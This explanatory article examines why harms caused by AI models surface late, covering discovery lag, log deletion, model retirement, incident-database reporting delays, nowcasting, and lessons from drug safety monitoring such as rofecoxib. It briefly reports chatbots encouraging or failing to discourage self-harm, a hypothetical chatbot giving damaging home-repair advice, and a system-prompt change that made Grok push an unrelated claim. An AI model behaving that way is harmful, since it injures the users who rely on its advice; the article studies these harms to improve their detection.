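# Detecting AI harms that surface long after the model that caused them shipped

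## From a model's output to a known harm: the delays and why they matter

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write computer code and help people make decisions. Many of their errors are noticed immediately, such as code that fails to run or a date the reader knows is wrong. Others take months or years to surface. A flaw in a program can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and bad advice can cause harm slowly. By the time someone discovers the harm, the developer has often withdrawn the model that produced the output and deleted the record of the exchange, so the evidence may be gone.

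Developers test models before release, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that real use can produce failures these tests do not anticipate. A test that lasts a few weeks also cannot show an injury that takes a year to develop. Finding late harms therefore depends mostly on watching what happens after release and keeping enough records to explain it.

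### The chain of dates

Six events occur between a model's release and the explanation of a harm it caused. In a hypothetical example, a homeowner asks a chatbot how to treat damp floor beams, and the chatbot recommends a sealant that traps moisture inside the wood.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | The developer releases the model |
| 10 June 2024 | The chatbot recommends the sealant, and the homeowner applies it |
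| 10 January 2025 | The beams begin to rot |
| 10 March 2026 | A surveyor finds the rot, and the homeowner links it to the chatbot's advice |
| 10 April 2026 | The homeowner reports the case to an incident database |
| 10 June 2026 | The developer works out which version of the model gave the advice |

*Latency* is the time from the output to the start of the harm, here seven months. *Discovery lag* is the time from the output to when someone links a harm to it. Here it is 21 months, including the latency, so the floor had been rotting for 14 months before anyone linked the damage to the output.

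*Attribution* means establishing which model version, in which product configuration, contributed to a harm, and how much. The beams were already damp before the homeowner asked anything, so a surveyor would have to judge how much of the rot the sealant added.

In incident databases, which are public archives of cases where AI appears to have caused harm or nearly did, the *reporting delay* is the number of days between an incident's recorded date and the date of a report about it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual range at days to months. The two best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, whose editors review articles and documents that contributors send in, and a monitor that sorts news stories automatically, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident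 Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second.

That figure depends on which date the editors choose. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to use the date of the harmful event or, failing that, the date when harm first occurred. If neither is known, editors may use the date of a lawsuit or complaint, then that of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the source. The homeowner's report has a delay of 669 days counted from the advice, or 455 counted from the first rot. If the editor can establish neither date and uses the date of the report itself, the delay is zero, so a short reporting delay is weak evidence that a harm surfaced quickly.

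An entry in such a database also may not identify the exact model involved, and it does not prove a technical defect. The rules that Atherton and McGregor set out require that the AI system played an important part in the chain of events.

### Why harms surface late

Four things can delay the discovery of a harm, and they need different remedies. Heavy use of a model shortens the wait for rare harms but does little about the other three causes of delay.

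**The injury takes time to develop.** Lung cancer appears decades after a person starts smoking, and the beams in the example took seven months to rot. If a million more homeowners had applied the same sealant in the same week, a million more floors would have become damp, but nearly all of them would still have been sound at Christmas.

**The harm is rare.** A single case looks like bad luck. Investigators need several before they can notice what the victims have in common, and more before they can check whether users of a product suffer the harm more often than other people do. How quickly cases accumulate depends on the number of users, since the expected number of cases is the number of users multiplied by the risk to each. Suppose a harm strikes one user in a million each week. A product with 100,000 weekly users will produce a case about every ten weeks, so ten cases will take almost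 two years. With 100 million weekly users, ten cases will occur in less than a day.

The largest chatbots have passed that size. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 850 million by that December, so even this very small percentage would come to well over a million people a week. The figure counts people at risk and doesn't measure whether the chatbot harmed them.

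More use produces more cases even when a product is getting safer, so analysts need to divide the number of cases by *exposure*, which Mengesha and colleagues define as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Exposure may be counted in miles driven, users or conversations. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while the share fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent. The researchers have only medium confidence in these estimates, which extrapolate from OpenAI's figures to all other companies' chatbots, but a list of incidents alone would not show that the count rose while the share fell.

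**The damage is spread across many people**, and no single person's loss is large enough to look like an incident. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. No single claimant can afford to pursue a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights* (Teo, 2025) borrows the term "slow violence" from writing on environmental justice to describe gradual, grinding effects of this kind.

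Widespread use of a model can make thinly spread harm harder to detect. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) argued in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that if a whole population has the same exposure to a cause, studies that compare the sick with the healthy, or the exposed with the unexposed, will fail to detect that cause. They will identify only the people who were most susceptible. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, such studies would lead investigators to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Investigators face a similar problem with a model that nearly everybody uses, because they have few non-users to compare with users.

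Incident databases are poorly suited to such damage. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to file a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events as an "issue", not an "incident". According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is still no settled way to count a harm that one model spreads across many people.

**The harm is visible, but nobody connects it to a model or reports it.** The surveyor might have blamed a leaking pipe. The homeowner might have forgotten where the idea of the sealant came from, or felt too foolish to mention it. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as six successive filters. The harm has to be detectable; someone has to recognise it as an AI failure; a record has to exist and survive; the record has to reach a person who reports it; the database has to pick up the report; and the report has to fit the database's definition. Because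 the pass rates multiply, fewer than two in a hundred cases would reach the database if half got through each filter.

Developers run automatic monitors over what their models produce, but these look mainly for content that breaks a rule, so they can miss a confident recommendation of the wrong sealant. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. They add that some harms with diffuse effects can be detected only through reports from the people affected. Having more users raises the chance that somebody will connect the harm to the chatbot, but if a million homeowners each blame the builder, none of them will report it. Abraham and colleagues therefore treat an empty record as "absence of evidence" and warn against reading it as a sign of safety.

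### Which model was it?

Once someone has made the link, an investigator has to find out what produced the output. A *model version* is one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Users usually reach a version through a product built around it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the main parts of that product: a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), scaffolding (the code that passes text in and out of the model), and tools such as a web browser. Products may also have filters that block certain answers and a memory of earlier chats.

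A company can change how a chatbot behaves without changing the model's weights. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who examined only the weights would have missed the cause.

New versions also arrive under old names. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed the name "chat-latest" at a new snapshot on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a business that used that name throughout the autumn was using several models. On 25 September OpenAI also fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images, which improved their results on visual tasks without changing their names. A brand name is therefore almost useless for attributing a harm to a model, and even a precise model name may need a date.

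A *log*, the stored record of an interaction, can settle the matter. It includes the inputs, the outputs, the time and technical settings such as the model version. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, Ezell and colleagues want developers to also keep the web pages and other outside material the model received, its written reasoning, and separate records for each piece of scaffolding. They want every incident report to state the exact model and system version so that investigators can group incidents from the same system and try to reproduce the failure. Public incident databases, which rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, do not contain the logs or these system details.

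### Evidence with an expiry date

Models leave service quickly. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. On Anthropic's customer page *Model deprecations*, a *deprecated* model is one that still works but has a replacement and a retirement date. Requests to a *retired* model fail, a state OpenAI calls "shutdown". Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available models.

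Retirement applies to a particular service. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, and Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers although it formally retired the model. Retirement also doesn't mean that the developer has destroyed the weights. But an outside investigator who wants to put the homeowner's question to the same version again usually can't access it in the ordinary way.

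Logs can be deleted much sooner. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers the option of having nothing stored. There are decent reasons for this, since records are costly to keep and contain a lot of private information. In the invented case, however, a 30-day rule would delete the log by 10 July 2024, six months before the beams begin to rot. If the developer retires the model in June 2025, the version leaves service nine months before the surveyor arrives. The developer can identify the version in the last line of the table only under the unstated assumption that somebody kept a record.

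Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. This works only if someone notices the harm before the period ends, because after that the logs are gone. Their second suggestion suits late harms better. They would store logs for longer from the outset where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) likewise accepts that finding delayed and diffuse effects may require developers to retain logs for extended periods. But someone has to choose in advance which uses warrant longer storage, and a question about floor beams would probably not have been chosen.

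## How late incidents reach public databases: self-driving cars and deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues measured reporting delays for two groups of entries in the AI Incident Database. One concerns self-driving vehicles, and the other concerns deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings made with AI to imitate real people. Harm comes quickly in both groups, because a crash injures people at once and a deepfake can mislead its audience on the day it appears. The delays therefore mainly reflect how long an event takes to get into the news. For an injury that develops slowly, the delay would also include the time before the injury appears.

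| | Self-driving vehicles | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 75 | 296 |
| Reports about them | 565 | 1,114 |
| Period | July 2014 to February 2025 | March 2017 to September 2025 |
| Reporting delay | Mean of 170 days | Median of 1 day and mean of 17 days (after 2021) |

The researchers' summary tables give a mean for vehicles and a median for deepfakes, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. The means still differ by a factor of ten, at 170 days for vehicles and 17 for deepfakes. But most vehicle incidents probably don't take half a year to surface. The curve the researchers fitted to the vehicle delays has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must be pulling the mean up.

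Deepfakes surface quickly partly because they only work if people see them. But a deepfake that nobody recognises as fake never enters the database, so the one-day median covers only those that somebody caught. Delays of several years were common for deepfakes from before 2019, because people discovered them in retrospect.

### Which dates the delay runs between

The vehicle incidents have more than seven reports each, and Abraham and colleagues do not specify whether the 170 days is an average over first reports or over all reports. The two averages could differ greatly. Under the rules Atherton and McGregor set out, editors add a later lawsuit, recall or regulator's finding to the original incident as a further report, not as a new incident. A report of a 2021 court ruling on a 2018 crash would therefore have a delay of three years, even if the crash had been in the news within hours. An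 average over all reports would overstate how long crashes take to become known.

When an incident has no clear date, editors have to use the date of the first report, which can make the delay look too short. A crash has an obvious date, and editors date a deepfake from the day it was first distributed. Slow harms are the most likely to lack a clear date, so this error mainly affects the cases with the longest true delays.

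Some harms have no clear start date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a scandal in the Netherlands, where officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. It is unclear when the authorities began using the parts of the algorithm that caused the problem, so an editor has to choose a date, and the measured delay depends heavily on that choice.

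The 170 days does not include the further wait between a news report and its entry in the database. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, puts this wait at days, weeks or even months but gives no measurements. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) measures the equivalent wait for armed conflicts by comparing weekly copies of a conflict database over almost a year to find the week in which each event first appeared. The delays varied substantially between countries. The AI Incident Database also publishes dated copies, so researchers could measure its delays in the same way.

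### Right truncation and nowcasting

The latest months in any such database are incomplete, because some incidents have already happened that nobody has reported yet. This makes recent periods look safer than they were, a bias known as *right truncation*. The standard remedy is *nowcasting*, which estimates how many events have already happened from the usual pattern of delays. Epidemiologists used it widely during the COVID-19 pandemic, when daily case counts lagged behind infections. In its simplest form the calculation is:

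estimated events = reported events ÷ F(t)

Here F(t) is the share of events that people normally report within t days.

Abraham and colleagues modelled the vehicle delays with a log-normal curve, which means that the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve. It suits data in which most delays are short and a few are extremely long. The logarithms have a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59, with delays in days, so:

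F(t) = Φ((ln t − 2.84) ÷ 2.59)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For 30 days, ln t is 3.40, which is 0.22 standard deviations above the mean, so F(30) = Φ(0.22) = 0.59.

| Time since the incident | Already reported | Still unreported | Estimated events for every 10 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 59% | 41% | 17 |
| Six months | 82% | 18% | 12 |
| One year | 88% | 12% | 11 |
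| Two years | 93% | 7% | 11 |

If a database contains 10 incidents that happened a month ago, then, about 17 have probably occurred.

The same arithmetic can make a new model look safer than an equally harmful old one. Suppose a developer released one model two years ago and another a month ago, and each caused 100 incidents in its first month. The database would now contain about 93 of the older model's incidents but only about 44 of the newer model's, so the newer model would appear less than half as harmful. The 44 is lower than the 59 in the table because some of the newer model's incidents happened just days ago. If the developer released an equally harmful model every few months, the latest one would always look like a big improvement.

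Analysts can avoid this mistake without any curve by comparing models at the same age. They would look up how many incidents the database contained for the older model one month after its release and compare that number with the newer model's total today. This requires a copy of the database from two years ago.

Truncation can also distort the mix of harms. In MIT's yearly charts of the database, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rises every year from 2021 to 2025. MIT warns about voluntary reporting and sampling bias in the accompanying notes but does not mention delay. If half of a year's incidents were deepfakes that surfaced immediately and the other half followed the vehicle curve, deepfakes would make up about 56 percent of the entries at the end of that year instead of 50. An effect of this size could not produce a rise that lasts several years,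 but it could exaggerate the most recent increase.

### What nowcasting cannot correct

Small numbers make the estimates imprecise. Even if the curve were exactly right, ten reports after 30 days would be compatible with about 12 to 26 events. If there are no reports yet, the estimate is zero however dangerous the model is.

F(t) also describes only events that somebody eventually reports. If half of all harms never reach the database, nowcasting will not recover them, because the analyst worked out the delays from reported events alone. The 17 in the example is therefore an estimate of how many events will eventually appear in the database, and the number that happened could be far higher.

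The method also assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* describes the major requirement for nowcasting as a good understanding of what causes the delays. In the deepfake data, delays fell from several years to about a day, and Abraham and colleagues leave models that allow for such changes to future work.

Part of that fall may be an effect of truncation. The researchers' data end in autumn 2025, so a deepfake made in 2017 could appear in them with a four-year delay, but an incident from spring 2025 could appear only if somebody reported it within months. Based on the researchers' monthly averages, about 106 of the 296 deepfake incidents date from the last eight months of the period, and none of those could have shown a delay of a year. The researchers found that 97.7 percent of the incidents after 2021 surfaced within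 four months, but this is a share of the incidents known so far, and some slower ones probably haven't been reported yet.

The researchers corrected the latest months of deepfake data by multiplying the counts by a factor capped at five. They acknowledge that this cap could leave recent months too low if the true delays have a longer tail. They also warn that incomplete recent data could make a problem falsely appear to be receding, and suggest that anyone monitoring incidents continuously wait for a decline to last several months before accepting it.

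### Does the delay curve fit?

The percentages in the table illustrate the method but are poor estimates of real delays, because they conflict with other figures from the same study. Abraham and colleagues corrected only the last six months of vehicle data because, they write, 95 percent of the delays they observed were shorter than that. On their fitted curve, however, 18 percent of incidents are still unreported after six months, and it takes about 1,200 days, or more than three years, for 95 percent to be reported.

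The means do not match either. The log-normal curve has a mean of about 490 days, nearly three times the 170 days that the researchers measured. They discarded delays of more than five years, which might explain why the measured mean is lower, but if the curve is also cut off at five years, its mean drops to about 110 days, which is too low. They chose the log-normal because it did better than the exponential and the Weibull, but that does not show that it describes the longest delays well.

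The choice between these figures matters most for late harms. The six-month window implies that last year's count is practically complete, while the curve implies that about one in eight incidents from a year ago is still missing.

The researchers removed every record with a delay of more than five years, along with those in which the report came before the incident. Together these made up 8 to 13 percent of records. A report that predates its incident is presumably an error, but one that arrives six years afterwards could be an error, a late article about an old crash, or evidence of a harm that took six years to discover. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) applies the same technique to thefts and leaks of personal data and leaves out every case with a delay of more than one year. Such limits simplify the calculations, but they exclude the harms that took longest to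 surface before anyone can measure how common those harms are.

### A check against California's collision reports

Delay would matter less if the database eventually caught up with events. Abraham and colleagues could test this for self-driving vehicles, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and penalises those that don't. The researchers compared the state's monthly totals with the database's from January 2019 to February 2025. (They count this as 85 months, although the dates span only 74.)

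The database's monthly incident counts and California's monthly collision counts are only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The database had no incidents in 46 months, although, according to the researchers, California had at least one collision in every month from January 2019 onwards.

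They then tested whether late reporting could explain the mismatch by shifting one series against the other by up to six months in either direction. Assuming the database was two months behind gave the best match, but this raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift gave a statistically significant result. They concluded that delay alone does not explain the mismatch.

The test is weak. With 85 months of data, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.21 to be significant, so 0.199 only just fell short. Shifting a whole series by two months also can't reproduce delays that vary from a day to several years. But the conclusion has better support in the appendices, where the researchers describe the database series as counting incidents by the date they happened. A crash from March that reached the press in June would still appear under March. Late reporting would mainly lower the counts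 for the most recent months, and could hardly distort the whole of a record that goes back six years.

The researchers also sorted the months into six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", once using the database and once using the state's reports. The two agreed in 15.3 percent of months, while chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.062. A regulator who used the database to judge whether crashes were becoming more common would have done little better than guessing.

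The two records once moved in opposite directions. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise suspended operations, and its collisions in the state's record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents in the database rose slightly over the following months, which the researchers attributed to a surge in media coverage. The increase is small enough to be chance, but anyone who followed only the database would have missed the fall in collisions.

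The low correlation overstates how much the press missed, because the two sources cover different kinds of incidents. The database includes near misses, incidents in other states and Tesla cars with a human supervising, none of which belong in California's count of collisions by test vehicles.

The written reports proved more useful than the counts. The researchers used them to identify three turning points in California: the first incident involving the robotaxi company Waymo in February 2016, the arrival of Cruise by June 2022, and its departure after the accident in October 2023. They argue that a panel of experts could use the database this way where no official record exists. However, they made these judgements themselves and in hindsight, so their evidence is weaker than a trial with outside experts would provide.

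Abraham and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Deadlines work well for collisions because the company usually knows about them immediately, but they can't speed up reports of harms nobody has noticed.

### Harms that never become news

California's record contains 793 collision reports, more than ten times the 75 incidents that the database had gathered worldwide in over a decade. Most of the missing collisions will never reach the database because no journalist will write about them. The database also depends on a small group of volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors appear to find incidents by chance, through articles they read.

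Public interest may affect which incidents reach the database. In the deepfake data, a rise of one standard deviation in monthly Google searches for "deepfake" went with 88 percent more recorded incidents, after the researchers controlled for the growing availability of deepfake software. The result is not statistically significant (p = 0.121), so it may be a coincidence. If it is real, a harm that nobody is currently talking about will seem rarer than it is.

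After adjusting for searches and software, the researchers placed the turning point for deepfakes in March 2022, although the raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023. Even with better statistics, nobody could have been confident of the change in the spring of 2022. The database contained fewer than one deepfake incident a month around that time, and the researchers' method used three more years of data to identify the change.

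The OECD's automatic monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event that appear further apart may become separate entries. Coverage of a lawsuit filed a year after an injury could count as a new incident. This would inflate the total and hide the delay, because the late article would not be linked to the original event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

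Both kinds of error concern harms that occur as events. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar archive, AIAAIC. Both archives define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden, so harms that build up gradually are unlikely to appear in either. Li and colleagues give the example of the loss of critical thinking, which researchers could detect only by measuring it over months or years. They suspect that deepfakes are over-represented, because the public understands them easily and finds them sensational.

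Someone who gradually becomes worse at a task after relying on AI cannot give a database editor a date of injury. There may be nothing to report until someone compares that person's work with their earlier work, as a clinical study in Poland did for doctors who perform colonoscopies. Incident reports can still prompt an investigation, as reports of side effects do for medicines regulators, but only if somebody suspects a connection and submits a report.

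## How medicine finds late harms: rofecoxib and diethylstilbestrol

Medicines regulators have decades of practice in finding harms that trials missed, but it still usually takes them years. Downing, Ross and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in the first decade of this century. By February 2017, 71, about a third, had left the market for safety reasons, gained a "black box" warning or prompted a public safety announcement. According to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*, such concerns came to light a median of 4.2 years after approval. Both figures are probably too low, because the most recent drugs had been on sale for only six or seven years and any problems that emerged later weren't counted.

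A drug is normally still being sold after 4.2 years. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, and an AI model on that schedule would probably have been out of service for around three years by then.

The wait is longer for the most serious cases. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined products that companies or regulators withdrew in at least one country, nearly all between 1953 and 2013.

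| Median interval | All 462 products | Products launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Much of the delay came after the first published report of the reaction. Drugs whose harms were reported quickly were not withdrawn any sooner after that report. In 71 percent of cases, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which suggests that formal studies were often never done.

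Newer drugs in this collection have shorter delays, partly because the search ended in 2014. A drug launched in 2005 could appear only if it was withdrawn in less than ten years. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing drugs over their first five years after approval, before and after a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's monitoring powers. Among drugs on which the FDA acted within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. However, the difference in timing across all the drugs was not statistically significant, and a five-year window can't show whether regulators have become faster at finding harms that take ten years to surface.

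### Rofecoxib: an early warning with two explanations

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and can cause stomach bleeding. Researchers thought the bleeding came from blocking COX-1, so they expected a drug that blocked only COX-2 to relieve pain equally well with less stomach damage. The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials by then, and the data showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

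The first warning came a year later. Merck had compared rofecoxib with naproxen in VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and the FDA received the results in June 2000. Heart attacks had struck 0.5 percent of the patients on rofecoxib and 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, according to Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

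Nobody in the trial took a placebo. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the US Senate in November 2004 that patients with untreated arthritis would have suffered and dropped out. Without a placebo group, the result could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and the early interpretation favoured the second explanation. But naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin does.

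A trial designed to measure the risk to the heart could have settled the question, but nobody started one. Merck instead tested rofecoxib for new uses, such as preventing growths in the colon, and monitored heart problems during those trials. Kweder defended this approach, arguing that such long, placebo-controlled trials offered the best chance of measuring the risk. In *COX-2 Inhibitors*, a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, Drazen (2005) argued that manufacturers should have treated the early results as a major danger signal, and that trials begun in 1999 to test the heart risk directly could have prevented substantial harm.

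The FDA added information about heart attacks to rofecoxib's label in April 2002. In September 2004, the colon trial showed that the drug increased cardiovascular risk, and Merck withdrew it that month, more than five years after its approval and over four years after the FDA received the VIGOR results. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the details. Of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, the rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92.

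More than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib by then. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, suggest that it may have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. They multiplied the number of users by the excess in the colon trial, 16 per 1,000 patients. The true number is probably much lower, because patients stayed in that trial for about 2.4 years on average, and many ordinary users took rofecoxib for much less time.

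### Why nobody noticed the heart attacks

The colon trial's rates show why a smaller study would have missed the harm. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to earlier research by Ross's group, cited by KFF Health News. In a six-month trial with 500 patients on rofecoxib and 500 on a placebo, researchers would have expected about four events in the first group and two in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even this estimate overstates the difference, because the gap between the groups in the colon trial opened only after 18 months.

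Individual doctors were unlikely to notice the harm either. A doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would have seen about three events every four years, instead of the normal three every eight years. Most of the patients were older people, who have heart attacks anyway, and nothing about an individual case pointed to the drug. Drazen concludes that voluntary reports can reveal an increase in a rare condition, such as sudden liver failure, but are much worse at revealing an increase in a common one. Yet a small percentage increase in heart attacks can hurt far more people than a large percentage increase in a rare disease.

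The relative risk of 1.92 implies that about 48 percent of the events among patients taking rofecoxib would not have occurred without it, but nobody can tell which ones. A patient who had to prove that the drug more likely than not caused their event could not do so with this figure alone, because 48 percent is just under half.

### Finding a signal in voluntary reports

Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to the FDA, which received more than two million such reports in 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar system for AI. An assessor can judge a single report with the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions, such as whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug and whether something else could explain it. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual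 Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) used the scale to test whether AI could help assess reports. A total of nine or more points makes the drug a "definite" cause, and five to eight a "probable" one. The scale adds points if a reaction stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts it, which works well for a rash but doesn't help with a heart attack.

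Analysts therefore also look for a *signal*, a pattern across many reports that suggests a drug may cause a harm and justifies an investigation. They can't calculate how often users suffer the harm, because the database doesn't record people who took the drug and were fine. Instead they check whether the harm makes up a larger share of the reports about this drug than of the reports about other drugs. This is *disproportionality analysis*, and one of its simplest measures is the proportional reporting ratio. The following numbers are invented.

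| | Reports of heart attack | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 15,000 | d = 985,000 | 1,000,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 3% ÷ 1.5% = 2

Analysts commonly require a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). The painkiller only just meets this standard.

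The ratio depends on what people choose to report, so it can change a great deal even if the number of heart attacks among the drug's users stays the same.

| Change in reporting | Heart attack reports for the painkiller | All reports for the painkiller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Doctors blame ten of the heart attacks on age and don't report them | 20 | 990 | 1.3 |
| News coverage prompts 100 more heart attack reports | 130 | 1,100 | 7.9 |
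| Patients send 1,000 more reports of nausea | 30 | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| A scandal adds 15,000 heart attack reports about a different drug | 30 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

In the fourth row, the painkiller looks safer for the heart only because it also upsets the stomach. The last row shows what Cutroneo and colleagues call masking, in which reports about one drug hide a signal for another. They warn against using the ratio to measure risk or compare the safety of two drugs. Complaints about AI models would have the same problem. If users sent thousands of complaints about a chatbot's tone, complaints about dangerous medical advice would make up a smaller share of the total, even if the chatbot gave such advice just as often.

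Publicity had a large effect on the rofecoxib reports. Patadia and colleagues examined a World Health Organization database using a more complex measure related to this ratio. They found no report linking the drug to a heart attack until late 2003. The signal crossed their threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, around the time of the withdrawal, and then grew to many times the threshold. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93 percent had happened before the withdrawal, but the reports came later. The researchers suspect that the news made doctors more willing to report and that lawyers encouraged patients to come forward.

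The search terms may partly explain the complete absence of earlier reports. Patadia and colleagues list three, including "acute myocardial infarction", but not the plain term "myocardial infarction" (heart attack). *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking preclinical off-targets*, a study of the FDA's database, found that heart attacks and strokes were a large proportion of rofecoxib reports from 1999 onwards. Much of the growth in reports after the VIGOR results appeared came from lawyers, while the number from doctors stayed flat. Voluntary reports therefore contained some warning before 2003, though it would have been difficult to separate from the effects of publicity.

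### Health records supply the missing denominator

Regulators can search health records instead of relying on someone to suspect a harm and report it. Prescriptions show who received a drug and for how long, and hospital records show who had a heart attack, whether or not a doctor connected the two. Analysts can then calculate a rate, which they can't do from voluntary reports alone. In the European records that Patadia and colleagues searched, which covered about 30 million people, patients had 49 heart attacks while taking rofecoxib in 2000, during about 5,562 person-years of use, or 8.8 per 1,000 person-years.

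They found a signal in these records from the third quarter of 2000, four years before it emerged in the voluntary reports. The heart attack rate was initially 4.5 times as high during use of the drug as without it, and the ratio later settled at around 2. Some of the excess was probably not due to rofecoxib, because people with arthritis already have a higher risk of heart disease and the method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. The researchers also note that records can take six months to a year to become available for analysis.

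Moslemzadeh and colleagues dealt with differences between patients in two ways, using records from British general practitioners. They first matched 3,218 rofecoxib users who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 users of the same age and sex who had not. Current users had an 18 percent higher rate of these events than people who had stopped at least six months earlier. If analysts had repeated the calculation each year after the launch, the link would have become statistically significant after three years.

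The other approach compared each patient with their own past, checking whether they were more likely to have been taking rofecoxib in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. This removes the influence of anything about the patient that stays the same, such as genes. It produced a signal after two years, but this earlier signal is less convincing because the use of a new drug grows rapidly after its launch. Patients are therefore more likely to be taking it in a recent period than in an earlier one even if it is harmless, which raises the ratio.

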